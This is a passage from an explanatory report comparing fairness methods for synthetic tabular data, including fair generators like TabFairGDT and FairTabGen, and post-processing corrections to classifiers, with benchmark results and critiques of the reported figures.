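For the bank's table, the tree would have one leaf for full-time applicants, with an approval rate of 0.67, and one for part-time applicants, with a rate of 0.225. If the program selects the full-time leaf, λ = 0.3 lowers its rate to 0.57, so a classifier trained on the synthetic table still approves full-time applicants and has a gap of 0.40 among real applicants. With λ = 1 the rate falls to 0.33, and the classifier refuses everyone. A tree for a real table has many more leaves, so less drastic solutions are possible.

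TabFairGDT has an advantage over FairGAN and TabFairGAN even in this small example, because it directly changes the relationship between X and Y that a classifier learns.

Panagiotou and colleagues compared TabFairGDT with several other fair generators, including TabularARGN, a commercial neural network that also generates columns one at a time and corrects the label at the end. The next table adds these two methods to the TabFairGAN results given earlier:

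| Dataset | Gap, real data | Gap, TabFairGDT | Gap, TabularARGN | Gap, TabFairGAN | AUROC, TabFairGDT | AUROC, TabularARGN | AUROC, TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.873 | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Bank | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.716 |
| KDD census | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.181 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.827 |
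| Utah income | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.840 |
| Alabama income | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.822 |

TabFairGDT reduced the gap on every dataset and never lowered AUROC by more than 0.023 compared with real data. TabularARGN was nearly as good overall, but it did much less on the Dutch census. (Panagiotou and colleagues write that only TabFairGDT improved fairness there. Their own results show smaller improvements for most of the other methods.)

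TabFairGAN failed on Bank and KDD census, but it had the smallest gap of the three on Adult, Utah and Alabama. TabFairGDT could not have matched those gaps by raising λ, which was already at its maximum. Using a lottery to reduce TabFairGDT's gaps to TabFairGAN's level would lower its AUROC to 0.72 on Adult, 0.75 on Utah and 0.63 on Alabama, well below TabFairGAN's scores. TabFairGAN may therefore still be the better choice for someone who needs a very small gap, provided a test on real records shows it works on their data.

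TabFairGDT has clearer advantages in realism and speed. A classifier trained to distinguish synthetic from real rows had an average AUROC of 0.54 for TabFairGDT, close to guessing, compared with 0.83 for TabFairGAN. On a table with 10 columns and 10,000 rows, TabFairGDT took about one second on an ordinary processor, while TabFairGAN took 72 seconds with a graphics card.

### FairTabGen: prompting a language model

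FairTabGen uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, instead of training a generator. It gives the model 200 real patient records from MIMIC-IV, a hospital database, with instructions to produce new ones that are realistic and causally fair. The label is whether a patient stayed in the hospital longer than four days.

According to *FairTabGen*, a classifier trained on the generator's output and tested on real records had a parity gap between Black and white patients of 0.001, compared with 0.012 when trained on DECAF's output and 0.065 when trained on real data. But its AUROC was only 0.644, compared with 0.816 for DECAF and 0.851 for real data. DECAF's result seems more useful, since it removed most of the gap with a small loss of AUROC.

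FairTabGen's listed precision of 0.905 and recall of 0.969 are hard to believe. They are compatible with an AUROC of 0.644 only if more than three-quarters of the test patients had the positive label, but then the scores listed for real data would be impossible. Some of these numbers must come from different tests. The model changed the racial mix from 82% white and 18% Black to about half and half, so its output would mislead anyone studying the hospital's patients.

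### Correcting the classifier instead

Someone who trains a classifier on a synthetic table can correct unfairness at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training rows or their weights, in-processing changes how the classifier learns, and post-processing changes its predictions.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight such methods on private synthetic data. They used four datasets, three kinds of classifier and privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Their main generator was AIM, a marginal-based method. They tested every classifier on real records withheld from the generator.

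Two post-processing methods did best. Reject option classification changes decisions about people near the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalized-odds post-processing changes some predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and original prediction. These probabilities are chosen to give both groups the same true-positive and false-positive rates with the smallest loss of accuracy.

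For example, the bank's classifier approves every full-time applicant and refuses the rest. We calculated from the bank's table that the best correction is to approve a random 42% of the part-time women and refuse a random 11% of the full-time men. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 0.56. The parity gap falls from 0.40 to 0.06, while agreement with the officers' decisions falls from 71% to 62%.

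The other methods were less effective with AIM's data. Reweighing gives more weight to approved women and refused men, for example, so that group and label are unrelated in the training data. It reduced the parity gap fairly reliably but lowered accuracy. Feldman and colleagues' repair had little effect. Learned fair representations, which convert each record into a form that hides the person's group, came close to parity but lost much of the data's utility. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which trains the classifier under a fairness constraint, preserved accuracy but improved fairness only moderately.

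To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi calculated each result's distance from perfect utility and no gap, measuring the gap by either parity or true-positive rates. The best post-processing method came closer than the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons and closer than the best in-processing method in 79%. Its average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-processing also slightly increased the difference in accuracy between groups, on average.

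Post-processing needs data from real people with known labels to set its probabilities, and the generator's privacy guarantee doesn't cover those people. Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the experiment with private calibration data and reached the same conclusion. They did not test GANs, because earlier benchmarks had found marginal-based generators more useful for private tables.

### Cuts in the generator against corrections afterwards

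Golob and colleagues added DECAF's settings to this benchmark, using MST as the generator. These are some of the parity gaps on real people, averaged over five runs:

| Correction | Adult, ε = 1 | Adult, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
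| Reject option classification | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Conditional-fairness cut in MST | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| Parity cut in MST | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

With the looser budget, the parity cut had the smallest gap on Adult, at 0.006, compared with 0.015 for equalized-odds post-processing. With the stricter budget, the two were nearly equal. Post-processing was clearly better on COMPAS at both budgets.

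The classifiers in this comparison were nearly useless, however. Golob and colleagues report that every method's accuracy was within about a percentage point of always predicting the more common label, or even lower. The result for equalized-odds post-processing on Adult points the same way. When both groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the remaining parity gap is

(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × data gap

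The gap between men and women in the Adult data is about 0.195. If the correction worked exactly, we estimate that a classifier with a gap of 0.015 had a true-positive rate only about 0.08 higher than its false-positive rate, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The ranking on Adult is therefore weak evidence for either method. MST is probably part of the problem, since Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that its data limited utility even with a loose privacy budget.

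Neither experiment included FairGAN or TabFairGAN, so they don't show how those GANs would compare with post-processing on the same data.

### The publisher's argument for a fair table

Golob and colleagues' main argument for changing the generator, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that a hospital or statistical agency can't control what people do with a table it publishes. Users can skip correcting their classifier, but they can't restore links that the generator left out of the table. Some users also can't apply post-processing, because they have no real labelled records for calibration or don't know each person's group when making decisions.

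Golob and colleagues go too far in claiming that a published table can include a fairness correction only if the generator is changed. A publisher could also generate an ordinary synthetic table, apply a pre-processing method and publish the result. With reweighing, the publisher would draw rows from the synthetic table in proportion to their weights. If the synthetic table was differentially private, the corrected one would be too.

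Reweighing alone might not help, though. In the bank's table, it gives men and women the same approval rate of 49%, but the rate is still 63% for full-time applicants and 27% for part-time ones. A classifier trained without the sex column learns the same rule as before, with a gap of 0.40.

A fair generator can fail in the same way, as Eitan and colleagues showed for TabFairGAN. The publisher's argument therefore holds only if the method reduces classifiers' gap on real people, and the publisher would need to test this with several kinds of classifier before releasing the table.

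Users may also predict a different label from the one the publisher had in mind. Hyrup and colleagues give the example of a financial table generated to be fair for loan decisions. Someone could use it to predict income instead, and the fairness correction would not guarantee that those predictions are fair. This objection applies to TabFairGAN, TabFairGDT and DECAF, which each correct a single chosen label.

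Their alternative, FLIP, has no designated label. It privately trains an autoencoder to compress records while making the compressed records of different groups more alike, then generates new records with a diffusion model. The goal is a table in which the protected attribute is independent of all the other columns together.

Meeting that goal does not ensure fair decisions about real people, since the generator described earlier that assigns sex by coin toss also meets it. Hyrup and colleagues report fairer predictions for several labels with FLIP, but those improvements must come from how FLIP changes the other columns.
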